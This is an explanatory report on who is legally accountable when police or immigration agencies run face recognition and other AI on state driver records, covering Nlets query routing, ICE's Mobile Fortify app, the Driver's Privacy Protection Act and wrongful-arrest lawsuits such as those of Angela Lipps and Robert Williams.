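# Who answers when one body's AI runs on another body's data

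## The parties, and how a model reaches another body's records

Public bodies and institutions often let others use the records they collect about people. Police officers across the country look up a state motor vehicle department's driving licence records during traffic stops. Hospitals share patient files with researchers, and tax offices share returns with other agencies. The bodies that gain access increasingly apply AI to the records, such as a model that compares one face with millions of stored photos or one that summarises case files. When somebody uses the records for a forbidden purpose or acts on a model's mistaken output, it is hard to decide who must answer for it, because one body holds the records, another runs the model, and often a third built it.

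Much of the public evidence comes from driver records in the United States. Each state has an agency, often called a department of motor vehicles (DMV), that licenses drivers and registers vehicles. Its database holds names, home addresses, photos and registrations. Most of what researchers know about misuse concerns lookups made without AI, in which an officer types in a licence plate number and reads the result. These lookups are still relevant to AI because a model can reach the same records through the same channels and leave much the same traces. The evidence about AI comes mainly from face recognition.

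### Who takes part, and what can go wrong

The *data holder* is the body that collected the records and controls access to them, such as a state DMV. An *intermediary* passes records or queries between the data holder and others. One example is Nlets, the nonprofit network that routes queries between US police agencies and state databases. Another is a fusion center, a state or regional office where local, state and federal agencies pool and analyse information. The *model operator* runs an AI model on the data holder's records. The *model supplier* makes that model or serves it to the operator, sometimes through an application programming interface (API), which lets the operator's software send requests to the model. The *person recorded* is the driver, patient or taxpayer the records describe, who may never learn that anyone beyond the data holder searched the file.

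*Wrong-purpose misuse* means using records for a purpose that the law or an agreement forbids. Washington State law prohibits state agencies from providing information to help civil immigration enforcement. Even so, the UW Center for Human Rights (2026), a research group at the University of Washington, verified 356 cases between August 2025 and mid-October 2026 in which immigration arrests followed federal agents' searches of licence plates in state records. In *Stopping the DMV-to-DHS Data Pipeline*, Marcos (2026) described how agents go to a place they consider "target rich", notice a car or a driver, look up the plate to get the owner's name, and check that name against their own databases. This can take minutes and doesn't require an AI model.

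*Wrong-output misuse* means harming someone by acting on a model's mistaken result. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* revealed one case, in which a face recognition app returned two different, incorrect names for a detained woman. An official of Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency, testified about the result. Such errors can lead an officer with a lawful purpose to detain the wrong person. Better accuracy would prevent them, but it would not prevent the use of a model for forbidden purposes. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) and two dozen other groups made that point in a letter to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), arguing that immigration agents' use of face recognition in the street would be just as disturbing if the technology never erred.

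The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, legislature or auditor. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than common usage, in which the word can mean anything from good conduct to blame. Applying the definition to shared records means establishing who must explain, to whom, on what evidence, and with what consequence.

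In the Washington plate searches, federal agents sent queries through the State Patrol's system to the licensing department's database, so three bodies might each owe an explanation. A judge, the state legislature or the arrested driver might demand one. The evidence would be a *query log*, which stores who requested which record and when. The consequence might be damages, discipline or loss of access. If one of these four elements is missing, the other three can be worthless, since even a court with full power to punish can do little about a search that left no trace. How much of a trace a search leaves depends largely on how the model, or the officer, reached the records.

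### Four access routes

A model can reach another body's records in four ways, listed here from the most visible to the data holder to the least.

| Route | What leaves the data holder | What the data holder can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search on request | The result | The request, the search and the result |
| Single query | One record or a handful | Which agency asked, for which record, and when |
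| Bulk copy | Many records at once | The transfer, but no later search |
| Training a model | Usually a bulk copy, traces of which persist in the model | The transfer, but neither the training nor the model's later use |

Whatever the route, the data holder depends on somebody else to learn what happened to a person after the record arrived.

When the data holder runs the search itself, it can ask for a reason and refuse. Georgia's Department of Driver Services has used face recognition on its own photos when a police agency or the FBI requested it, according to *Resources/Database Info*, a compilation by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. Florida chose a looser arrangement, in which 273 partner agencies (as of 2019), 17 of them federal, shared a face recognition system with 19 million licence photos (as of 2015). Staff who handle requests by hand don't always stop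 the forbidden ones. Immigration officers used to email Washington's licensing department for licence applications and photos. *Roadside Assist* (2026), from the UW Center for Human Rights, reports that employees released data on as many as 900 people this way between May 2018 and January 2019, despite a governor's order against such help.

### A single query through Nlets

Nlets is a switchboard and not a database. It carries questions to the bodies that hold the records and carries the answers back. Suppose a federal agent in Washington wants to know who owns a parked van. *Roadside Assist* contains enough detail to follow the query from end to end:

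1. The agent enters the plate number and chooses a *message key*, a short code for the type of query. RQ is a registration query, and RNQ is a search of registrations by name. With QV or QW the agent enters a plate or vehicle identification number and gets back files on the registered owner, including any civil immigration warrants.
2. The query carries the agency's Originating Agency Identifier (ORI), a nine-character code that the FBI issues. The first two characters stand for a state. The next three stand for a county or for the initials of a federal agency.
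3. Nlets checks the ORI to confirm that the agency may receive the information.
4. Nlets forwards the query to the state that holds the record. One law enforcement body in each state runs the connection. In Washington it is the State Patrol, whose ACCESS system passes the query to the Department of Licensing's database.
5. The database replies automatically, and the answer travels back to the agent.

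Nlets gives an average of about 1.5 seconds for the whole trip. In 2020 it advertised 1.79 seconds.

The check in the middle concerns only the agency, so a valid ORI opens the record whatever the agent wants it for. Requests from federal agencies do not state a purpose, as members of Congress warned state governors in November 2025 in letters published by Senator Wyden's office (2025). The UW Center for Human Rights has reproduced one message record, from 16 November 2025, that gives an idea of what the system keeps. Its legible lines show a message number, the time to the second, the key RQ and the ORI WADOL0000, and other lines are redacted. An auditor with full records of this kind could establish who asked about which plate and when, but not whether the search was for a stolen car or for someone to deport. None of the legible fields would distinguish an officer who types one plate from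 software that submits every plate a camera picks up.

No state employee takes part in the exchange, and the members of Congress also saw this as a gap. Many state policies restrict what employees may do, but an automated system that routes queries is not an employee. Other policies bind the motor vehicle department, although the state police usually connect the state to Nlets. It can therefore be hard to name anyone on the data holder's side who made a decision and could explain it.

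The letters also include national figures that Nlets had supplied to Congress. In the year before 1 October 2025, the network carried more than 290 million queries for DMV data, or about nine every second. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people inside the country, sent 292,114 of them. Homeland Security Investigations, an investigative branch of ICE counted separately in the letters, sent 605,116. Together they sent about 0.3% of the queries, and nearly all the rest came from other agencies among the roughly 18,000 with access in the United States and Canada. At that volume nobody can read each query, so any check a state makes beforehand has to be automatic.

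The 0.3% is a poor guide to federal use as a whole because it leaves out CBP and every other federal agency. Washington State alone counted 2,671,776 federal queries in the first eleven months of 2025, including border checks. That is about three times what ICE and Homeland Security Investigations sent to all the states in a year. The national figures also do not separate queries typed by a person from those generated by software, so they do not measure AI use.

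Each state decides what data to share with outside agencies. All 50 states and the District of Columbia let them search by licence number, and 20 states and the District also allow searches by name and date of birth. Requiring a licence number should make trawling harder, but the signatories pointed out that data brokers sell those numbers. Forty-one states share licence photos, which could be used for face recognition.

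### Copies and training

Enough single queries can add up to a copy of the records. Given a list of licence numbers, one connection that waited 1.5 seconds for each answer could collect 57,600 records in a day. In October 2025 DHS gave notice of a plan to connect Nlets data to SAVE, its system for checking citizenship. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project has catalogued the episode, and a privacy advocate told Route Fifty (2025) that DHS appeared to want the network for "mass extraction" of licence data, well beyond targeted enforcement.

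In a *bulk copy*, many records move at once, and the recipient can then search them without asking again. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration demanded records on 17 million commercial drivers, including names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers, from a nationwide database that states use to check licences. New York alone queries it some 30,000 times a day. Pinder (2026) reported in *A tussle over driver's license data that could affect NY, NJ commutes* that the administration threatened to end the database's federal funding unless it got the records by 17 August. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia joined a lawsuit to stop the transfer. They alleged that the transport agency behind the demand meant to pass the data to DHS for immigration enforcement, and that DHS might act on it even where it was incomplete or wrong. DHS said it was targeting dangerous drivers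 who were in the country illegally and did not know traffic laws or English.

In their court filing, the states called the demand part of an effort to build a "nationwide surveillance system" (Robles, 2026, *Blue states seek to stop DHS from accessing commercial driver's license database*). By early September DHS had turned to a subpoena. According to Fry and Johnson (2026), in *As California debated sharing data on drivers*, it went to the nonprofit organisation that runs the database, while California was preparing to share more data with that organisation. DHS was now seeking the records from an intermediary, and the states that had collected them could only sue over a demand addressed to someone else.

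That dispute does not depend on an AI model, but a model operator needs the same kind of bulk copy to link files, score people or search by face. Once the operator has the copy, the data holder's query log does not record any of those uses.

In training, the operator or supplier goes beyond copying the records and uses them as examples to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it performs a task better. Deleting the copy afterwards does not reverse those adjustments, and the finished model can go to customers who never dealt with the data holder. The data holder has no technical means of detecting this itself and must rely on what the operator discloses. DHS, for example, publishes an inventory of its AI uses, from which FedScoop reported that the department's AI coding tools were not trained on agency data.

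A model can search another body's records without being trained on them. For example, a face recognition model can compare a new photo with every licence photo in a state without any change to its parameters.

### How a face search works

The software first finds the face in a photo and corrects for its size and angle. A neural network then converts the face into a *face template*, a list of often several hundred numbers. The network is trained to produce similar lists for photos of the same person and dissimilar lists for photos of different people. The Washington State Department of Licensing's *Facial recognition* page describes the department's own system more plainly, as software that builds a template from features such as eye sockets, cheekbones and the sides of the mouth, and compares it with all the photos in the database. The department uses the system to catch applicants who already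 hold a licence under another identity.

Comparing two templates produces a similarity score. The operator sets a *threshold*, and the system returns the stored photos that score above it, best first, as a *candidate list*. Some systems return the top ten or twenty photos whatever their scores, so a search for someone who is not in the database still returns lookalikes. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more true ones. The operator has to balance the two errors, and the person recorded has no say in that decision.

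The number of false matches in a search depends as much on the size of the database as on the quality of the model. If *f* is the false match rate, meaning the chance that photos of two different people score above the threshold, and *N* is the number of stored photos, a search produces an average of *N* × *f* false matches. If *f* were one in a million, a phone that checks faces against a single stored template would almost never let a stranger in. But a search of 200 million photos would produce an average of 200,000,000 × 0.000001 = 200 false matches, each with a real person's photo.

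Competent operators of large databases set much stricter thresholds than that. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests face recognition models, measures how often a search returns at least one false match when the person is not in the database. In its published comparisons, NIST commonly fixes this share at 0.3% and reports how many true matches each model then misses, on databases of up to 12 million people. With 12 million photos, a 0.3% share implies a false match rate of about one in four billion. If an operator kept that threshold and enlarged the database to 200 million, about 5% of such searches would return the wrong person, assuming errors grow in proportion to size. The 200 false matches therefore illustrate the arithmetic and are not an estimate for any working system.

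However, face recognition is less accurate on the street than in laboratory tests. The best results come from frontal, well-lit photos, and EPIC noted that accuracy falls on the poorer images that officers are likely to take in the field. Error rates also vary by race. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), NIST found that many models produced 10 to 100 times as many false positives for Asian and African American faces as for white ones in one-to-one comparisons. Models have improved since, but the average error rate can still be much lower than the rate for the people officers scan most.

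### Mobile Fortify

The most prominent face search on American streets is Mobile Fortify, an app on immigration agents' phones. DHS dates its use to May 2025. An agent photographs someone, and the app sends the photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, a border and airport system, for matching. If that fails, the agent can photograph the person's fingerprints to search DHS's main biometric database. ICE does not let people decline. A match can bring up a name, date of birth, possible citizenship status and family relationships, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight*, which draws on an internal DHS privacy screening. CBP keeps every photo and fingerprint, along with the location, for 15 years, even if nothing matched or the person is a US citizen.

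Two agencies share the role of model operator for this app. CBP built it and runs the matching, while ICE agents choose whom to scan and act on the result. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists Mobile Fortify under both agencies and labels the ICE entry "high-impact". NEC Corporation supplies the model, according to Biometric Update and *Mobile Fortify*, a February 2026 advisory from the advocacy group Just Futures Law. An ICE agent who detains the wrong person can point to CBP's match. CBP can reply that it returned a possible match and detained nobody, and NEC is even further removed from the detention.

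ICE and CBP also treat a match differently. ICE officials have described it as a "definitive" determination of a person's status that lets an officer disregard a birth certificate. EPIC observed that CBP turns to identity documents when there is a problem with a match. A 2023 DHS directive forbade using face recognition as the sole basis for an enforcement action, and EPIC asked the department to confirm whether it still applied. ICE's position matters for accountability because it lets officers disregard the evidence that could expose an error. A person the app misidentifies then has little left to show a forum, at least until a judge becomes involved.

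DHS has published little about Mobile Fortify that an outsider could use to question it. In an internal screening, DHS privacy officers found that the app required a full privacy impact assessment and a public notice of the records it creates. ICE instead relies on a 2019 assessment of a different database. EPIC and Biometric Update both objected that the 2019 assessment covers people ICE is already investigating or seeking to remove, while agents can use the app on anyone they meet.

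Reports differ on how many images the app draws on. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images* based its figure of 200 million on user manuals its reporters saw. Half a year later, Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) took its figure of 1.2 billion from federal records. The figures may count different things, since an app can draw on a database without comparing each scan with every photo in it. If the app did compare each scan with every photo, a hypothetical false-match rate of one in a million would give 1,200 false matches per search with the larger database and 200 with the smaller. Just Futures Law put the number of times the app has been used at more than 100,000.

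Local police are also getting a version. Cox (2026), in *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*, revealed an app for local officers who make immigration arrests on ICE's behalf, potentially at more than a thousand agencies. It compares a face with more than 250 million government records and keeps the photos for 15 years, according to NPR's *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app* (2026). The officer sees either an instruction not to detain or arrest the person, or a reference code for getting more information from ICE. It is uncertain whether the app uses the same underlying technology as Mobile Fortify. With that design, the officer sees no score or list of candidates and could explain the stop only by repeating what the screen displayed.

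### Do licence photos feed these searches?

In November 2025 the members of Congress wrote that it was unclear whether ICE used driver's licence photos for face recognition. Later evidence has reduced the uncertainty but not removed it. Much of the confusion comes from treating two different operations as one. An app can match a face against federal photos and then fetch the person's driver record, or it can match the face against the licence photos themselves.

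There is some evidence that Mobile Fortify can fetch records through Nlets. The members of Congress cited press reports that it can, and a February 2026 advisory from Just Futures Law repeated the point, adding that these records could include driver data from state DMVs. The advisory also lists several federal systems from which the app can pull data, but says it is not publicly known whether the app can match faces against the photos in them. NPR's June 2026 account of the local police app names visa records and the Traveler Verification Service among the sources of comparison photos and does not mention state licences.

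The most direct evidence predates the app. *Roadside Assist* quotes a 2019 statement by ICE, from court proceedings in New York, that the agency used DMV photos for line-ups and "while conducting facial recognition searches to identify individuals or targets". It is unclear from the statement whether ICE searched whole state collections or compared one licence photo at a time with pictures held elsewhere. Nlets suits the second method better, because an agent queries it with a name, a licence number or a plate and gets back information about one person. To search a state's drivers by face, someone would first have to obtain the photos in bulk or collect them query by query.

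Immigration agents received licence photos well after 2019. RANGE Media described how federal agents got the home address and identifying photos of a Washington man, Tiul Caal, from his licence record. The agents detained him and his daughter over missed check-ins, a civil matter. By July 2026 the governor's office was saying that the state had removed CBP's ability to view licence photos through Nlets, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *UW report says Washington driver data was used in 58 immigration arrests*. Neither account shows whether or how anyone ran a face recognition model on the photos. Washington could not have found out from its own logs, because when an agent retrieves a licence photo and then submits it to a model, the state records only an ordinary request for a photo.

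## Who the law holds answerable

Even when a search leaves a trace, the person whose data was searched needs a law that makes somebody liable for it. A federal statute, the Driver's Privacy Protection Act (DPPA), covers wrong-purpose misuse of American driver records, but it permits nearly everything a government agency does in the course of its work. No comparable statute covers wrong-output misuse. People whom the police wrongly arrest after a face search have to rely on general civil rights law, and their claims are mostly against the department that made the arrest. The wrong-purpose cases below concern lookups made without an AI model, while the wrongful arrests all began with a face recognition model.

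### The Driver's Privacy Protection Act

Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act (DPPA) in 1994, after a stalker got an actress's home address through a request at a local DMV and murdered her. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a state DMV and its staff and contractors may not knowingly disclose personal information from a motor vehicle record, except for fourteen permitted uses. Personal information includes a driver's name, address, photo, licence number and Social Security number. Nobody else may knowingly obtain or disclose it for a use outside those fourteen, or make a false representation to get it.

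The permitted uses include insurance investigations, court proceedings, research and notices to the owners of towed cars. The broadest covers any government agency, including a court or police force, "in carrying out its functions", and any private company acting on the agency's behalf. A DMV may release photos, Social Security numbers and medical details without the driver's consent for only four of the fourteen uses. Government functions are one of the four, so a DMV may still give licence photos to the police.

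The DPPA's exception for government functions depends on the purpose of a search, not its method. A police force that compares a burglar's face with every licence photo in the state is carrying out its functions, just like an officer who looks up one plate. The exception also covers a model supplier working for that force under contract, and ICE when it looks for people to deport. A search can therefore break Washington's rules on immigration enforcement and still be permitted under the DPPA. But the Act only allows DMVs to disclose records for government functions and does not require them to, so New York could pass its Green Light law, which keeps the state's DMV records from immigration agencies.

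The closest thing to an audit right in the Act is a duty on recipients who pass records on. They must keep a list for five years of who received the information and for which permitted purpose, and must show it to the DMV on request. A fusion center that gives a driver's record to another agency would have to list the agency and the purpose. The duty does not cover use, so an agency that obtains a bulk copy and runs its own model on it does not have to list any of its searches. If the agency sends the records to a supplier's model through an API, it has arguably passed them on, but an entry naming the supplier and the general purpose might be enough.

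The Act has three means of enforcement:

| Who can act | Against whom | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver, in a federal court | A person who knowingly obtains, discloses or uses a record for a purpose outside the list | Damages of at least $2,500, legal costs and court orders, plus punitive damages for wilful or reckless disregard of the law |
| Federal prosecutors | A person who knowingly breaks the Act | A fine |
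| The US Attorney General | A state DMV with a policy or practice of substantial noncompliance | A penalty of up to $5,000 a day |

The DPPA's definition of a "person" excludes states and their agencies, so a driver can sue an officer, a city or a data broker, but not the DMV that released the record or the state police who connected it to Nlets. Only the Attorney General, who belongs to the same administration as DHS, can penalise a DMV, so a penalty for giving DHS too much is unlikely. A driver can sue a federal agency for damages only if the law clearly waives the government's immunity, and the Act does not expressly do so.

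Drivers in Minnesota tried to get around the exclusion by suing the state commissioners responsible for the database, along with the cities and counties whose officers had looked them up. In *McDonough v. Anoka County* (2015), a federal appeals court let some claims against local governments proceed, because lookups late at night or by several agencies in quick succession suggested that the officers had no police purpose. It dismissed the claims against the commissioners, who had not themselves disclosed anything for an improper purpose. The court also held that the four-year time limit runs from the lookup, not from its discovery, so drivers who are never told about a search can lose the right to sue before they know they have it.

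### A reseller's duty of care

Records often pass through several hands before someone misuses them. In October 2009, Aron Leifer quarrelled on a New York street with the driver of a car owned by Erik Gordon. Leifer noted the number plate, typed it into a website the next day and paid $39. Within hours he had Gordon's name and home address, and Gordon accused him of using them to find and threaten his family. The website belonged to Arcanum, a private investigation firm. Arcanum had no direct access to New York's records and bought them from Softech, a data broker that had it.

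Leifer settled, leaving the question of whether the two companies between him and the DMV were also liable. In *Gordon v. Softech Int'l, Inc*, Judge Chin (2013), writing for a federal appeals court, held that a reseller is not automatically liable for what its customers do but must take reasonable care to check that they have a permitted purpose. He reasoned in part that because punitive damages require wilful or reckless conduct, ordinary damages must require something less. He added that the right to sue would be "toothless" if a reseller could protect itself just by collecting promises.

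Arcanum's website required customers to choose from fourteen purposes, all supposedly permitted, so no choice would disqualify them. Leifer chose "Insurance Other". He gave a false name that did not match his credit card and claimed to work for a company that no longer operated. The court decided that a jury could find Arcanum careless for checking none of this. It cleared Softech, which knew Arcanum as a licensed investigator and had its written promise to use the records lawfully.

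Chief Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented in part. He read "knowingly" to mean that a reseller must know the purpose is improper, and he thought the majority had invented a negligence rule with no clear limits. He argued that the warning signs were visible only because lawyers had gone looking for them afterward. To find them beforehand, a reseller would need staff to investigate every order in a business of small, quick transactions. He also observed that the Act treats resellers and DMVs alike, so a sound rule for one should work for the other, yet the majority had expressly limited its ruling to private resellers.

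That limit matters most for public data holders. As Chin noted, another appeals court had decided in *Roth v. Guzman* (2011) that a state DMV was not liable unless it actually knew the recipient would use the records improperly. Under such a rule, a data holder is safer if it asks fewer questions. Even for resellers, the duty has proved hard to enforce. To hold the reseller liable in the later trial, the jury had to find both an impermissible purpose and a breach of reasonable care, according to the 2016 appeal ruling quoted in Alexi's *Gordon v. Arcanum Investigations, Inc*. The jury found for the reseller, and the appeals court upheld the verdict, as Mealey's (2016) reported.

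Automation has made the argument about menus more relevant. Software can select a permitted purpose as easily as Leifer did, and thousands of times an hour. If courts applied the duty of care to such requests, checking each request's stated purpose separately would probably not be enough, because the warning sign might be the number of requests.

### Van Buren and the open database

Federal computer crime law might seem better suited to punishing officers who abuse their access. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, agreed to look up a licence plate for about $5,000. The man who paid him claimed to want to know whether a woman he had met at a strip club was an undercover officer, but he was helping the FBI with a sting. Van Buren ran the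 plate from his patrol car using his own valid login. His department's policy forbade searches for personal purposes, and a jury convicted him.

The Supreme Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that people exceed their authorised access when they enter files or databases that are closed to them. If the database is open to them, a bad motive does not make the search a crime under this statute. Otherwise, she argued, employees who read the news on a work computer against company policy could be criminals. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that permission usually depends on purpose. He gave the example of a valet, who may drive a customer's car to park it but not for a joyride.

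The ruling removed the threat of prison under the computer crime law for an officer with a valid login and a forbidden purpose. Van Buren's search was still illegal under the DPPA, because selling a lookup is not a police function, but the only criminal penalty under that law is a fine. The ruling's reasoning would also seem to protect someone who connects software to a database that is open to their agency. To use the computer crime law against such a person, a data holder has to bar certain users or certain queries. A footnote in the opinion left open whether a contract or policy can ever do this, or whether only a technical barrier counts.

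### Why state purpose bans fail

Because federal law permits most government searches of driver records, several states have tried to ban sharing the records for immigration enforcement. In November 2025 letters to governors from Senator Wyden's office, members of Congress wrote that such bans are often ineffective. Some bans omit the state police, and others omit the computers that answer queries. Many also apply only to queries made for immigration enforcement, so they don't apply to a query with no stated purpose.

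The Keep Washington Working Act of 2019 is a good test of these criticisms because its wording is broader than most. It prohibits state and local police from giving immigration authorities non-public personal information in non-criminal matters, except where the law requires it. It also restricts the use of state agencies' staff and equipment to help enforce federal measures that target residents solely for reasons such as their immigration status. As written, the law covers both the State Patrol and its computers. It still did not prevent the 356 arrests that the UW Center for Human Rights linked to plate searches, because the State Patrol's system could not distinguish queries for immigration enforcement from other queries.

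A compulsory purpose field would help only if agents filled it in honestly. The members of Congress did not expect them to, and wrote that federal officers face no meaningful legal consequences for giving a false reason. The DPPA does prohibit false representations, but an agent who gives no reason has not made one. If a state required a reason and an agent lied, federal prosecutors would decide whether to bring a case.

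State officials can enforce a purpose ban more easily against agencies in their own state. In March 2025 Washington's attorney general sued the Adams County sheriff's office under the Keep Washington Working Act, alleging among other things that it had shared residents' personal information with immigration officials. The state could point to particular people who had chosen to help. In an automated exchange, the only choice to challenge is the earlier decision to leave the connection open. The members of Congress doubted that the elected officials responsible for that decision understood it, since few had received a full briefing on how their state shared data. They urged governors to block immigration agencies' automatic access, so that employees would have to review those agencies' requests first.

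### Angela Lipps: the wrong photo in the search

Wrong-output misuse raises a different problem, because the police may have the right to run the search. In April and May 2025, someone used a fake US Army identity card to take thousands of dollars in a bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota. A police investigator in neighbouring West Fargo, working on a similar case, ran the photo on a fake card through the department's face recognition software. It returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee, as a possible lead. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) takes this account from her court complaint.

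West Fargo shared the result with Fargo's police at their request. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photos from the bank. MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* reports that the chief, Dave Zibolski, later acknowledged that the photo on a fake card does not necessarily show the person carrying it. The software may therefore have made no mistake. If the thief's card had a picture of Lipps on it, the match was correct but did not show who had gone to the bank.

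This distinction had been lost by the time Lipps was charged. According to the charging documents described in FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, the authorities had used face recognition to identify her as the suspect in the surveillance videos. A record attached to the result, showing which photo West Fargo had submitted, might have corrected this, though a better model would not have.

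US marshals arrested Lipps in July 2025, according to O'Neal's *Grandmother Held Without Bail After AI Software Error*. She spent several months in a Tennessee jail, where the authorities also had to resolve alleged probation violations from an unrelated case. She was then taken to North Dakota, where she could not pay a $100,000 bond. Her bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and she left jail on Christmas Eve after more than five months in custody. By then she had lost her home and car. The probation matter may affect how much of her time in custody a court attributes to Fargo, but it does not explain why she was charged with the fraud.

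West Fargo's police had been more cautious with the same lead. They told MPR News they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone over the incident in their own city.

### Whom Lipps sued

Lipps filed a federal lawsuit on 15 September 2026, seeking $10 million. *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reported that the suit makes five claims against the City of Fargo and Lucas Heck, the detective who requested the arrest warrant. The claims include malicious prosecution and a violation of her civil rights. The complaint also alleges that the department failed to train and supervise officers in using face recognition. It does not accuse Heck of running the software himself.

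Many other bodies were involved in the case or held evidence about it. Before suing, Lipps's lawyers demanded documents from seven of them, including the US Marshals Service and the state's fusion center, according to KFGO's *Angela Lipps*. Cass County produced some records, but Fargo's police refused, citing an open investigation. The lawsuit names neither West Fargo, which ran the model, nor the company that supplied it.

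The law helps to explain that choice. Civil rights suits of this kind rely on Section 1983, a statute that lets people sue those who violate their constitutional rights while acting under state law. Prosecutors have absolute immunity for the decision to bring charges. A department that shares a lead has not arrested anyone, so it can argue that another department's decision caused the harm. The detective who requests the warrant is closer to the arrest. The Supreme Court held in *Malley v. Briggs* (1986) that even a judge's approval does not protect an officer in that position if no reasonably competent officer would have thought the evidence sufficient.

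Suing the city is harder than suing its detective. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, not merely because its employee broke the law. Poor training can count, but only if it amounts to deliberate indifference to people's rights. Lipps therefore has to show more than a careless reading of West Fargo's result.

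Fargo has denied all of Lipps's allegations and asked the judge to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would prevent her from bringing it again. The request was pending on 2 December, when Electric 94.9 published *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident's $10 million suit* (2026). Zibolski had admitted in March that the department made errors, which should help Lipps, although an error is not necessarily a constitutional violation. She may also be able to use an email that Kramer described in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error*. The email notified six Fargo detectives of her arrest in July 2025, nearly five months before the police say they knew.

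The department changed its rules before the lawsuit. Zibolski temporarily banned using other police departments' face recognition and promised training. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), a policy dated 25 March, treats the technology as a source of investigative leads. But Fargo has no face recognition software of its own and relies on state and federal databases. The ban therefore excludes West Fargo, but one body still runs the model and another acts on the result.

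A plaintiff can name the model operator as a defendant, as a Minnesota case shows. Police arrested Kylese Perryman, then 19, although he had forearm tattoos and the suspect did not. He spent five days in detention. He sued the city of Bloomington, Hennepin County and a county detective, along with the unidentified county employees who operated the face recognition software and made recommendations from it (ACLU of Minnesota, 2023). The county asked the court to dismiss his claims of false arrest, failure to train and civil conspiracy (Minnesota Lawyer, 2023). Perryman had a stronger basis for suing the operator than Lipps would have had for suing West Fargo, because a county detective was also involved in the investigation.

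### Robert Williams and the licence photo

The best-known wrongful arrest in America to result from a face search of driver records is that of Robert Williams. In 2018 a thief stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The city's police sent a still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, who searched a database that included driver's licence photos. The results included an old licence photo of Williams. In their report, the state police warned in capital letters that the result was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for an arrest.

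Detroit police put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. The line-up added little to the face search, because the model had matched Williams on his resemblance to the man in the video and the contractor made much the same comparison.

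Williams sued Detroit, its police chief and the detective, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result, or on a line-up that follows directly from one without independent evidence. The city also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which its police used face recognition to obtain arrest warrants. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. For Detroit, the settlement met every part of Bovens's definition of accountability, including a forum that could impose consequences. It did not bind the Michigan State Police, who ran the search, or the state department that collected the photo.

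Suing those state bodies for damages would have been close to hopeless. In *Will v. Michigan Department of State Police* (1989), which involved the same police force, the Supreme Court held that a state is not a "person" under Section 1983. The DPPA also excludes states from its definition of a person, and it permits use in criminal investigations anyway. An American driver whose licence photo leads to a wrongful arrest will therefore usually have a claim only against the local police and their officers.

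There is a good argument for putting most of the responsibility on the local police, who decide whether to make an arrest and can check an alibi or compare tattoos first. But they cannot check everything. The operator chooses the threshold and the length of the candidate list, and knows which photo it searched with. If only the arresting department pays for mistakes, the operator has little financial reason to explain its results clearly.

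### When a federal agency runs the model

People whom Mobile Fortify misidentifies cannot sue ICE and CBP agents under Section 1983, as Williams did in his case, because it covers officials acting under state law and these agents act under federal law. The Supreme Court has made it very difficult to sue federal agents personally for constitutional violations, in rulings such as *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), which concerned a Border Patrol agent, and *Goldey v. Fields* (2025), which concerned federal prison officers. The Privacy Act of 1974 provides damages for some wilful misuse of federal records, but only to citizens and lawful permanent residents.

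The most promising route is the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows claims against the government for false arrest by federal officers. The Act exempts decisions that involve discretion, and the government could argue that relying on a match is one. *Martin v. United States* (2025) may show how far courts will accept that argument. An FBI team raided the wrong house in Atlanta after its leader relied on a GPS device. The Supreme Court revived the family's lawsuit but sent it back to the lower court to decide whether the discretion exception applied.

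### Controllers and processors in Europe and Britain

European data protection law assigns responsibility before anything goes wrong. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Britain's version of it, a *controller* decides why and how to use personal data, and a *processor* handles the data on the controller's behalf. Bodies that make those decisions together are *joint controllers* and must agree who is responsible for what. Each body's role depends on what it actually does, so a processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use.

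A hospital that hires a company to run a model on its patient files would normally be the controller, with the company as its processor. Article 28 requires a contract between them that limits the company to the hospital's documented instructions. The company must give the hospital all the information needed to show compliance, and must allow audits and inspections. It needs the hospital's authorisation before bringing in a subcontractor, and it remains liable to the hospital for that subcontractor's performance.

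AI services can involve long chains of subcontractors, such as a software company that uses another company's model on a third company's servers. In Opinion 22/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, concluded that a controller should have the identity of every processor in the chain readily available. The controller must also verify that each processor offers sufficient guarantees, and check more thoroughly when the risks are greater. It need not routinely demand every subcontract. By comparison, a DMV can learn who received its records from the DPPA's five-year list, but only if it asks.

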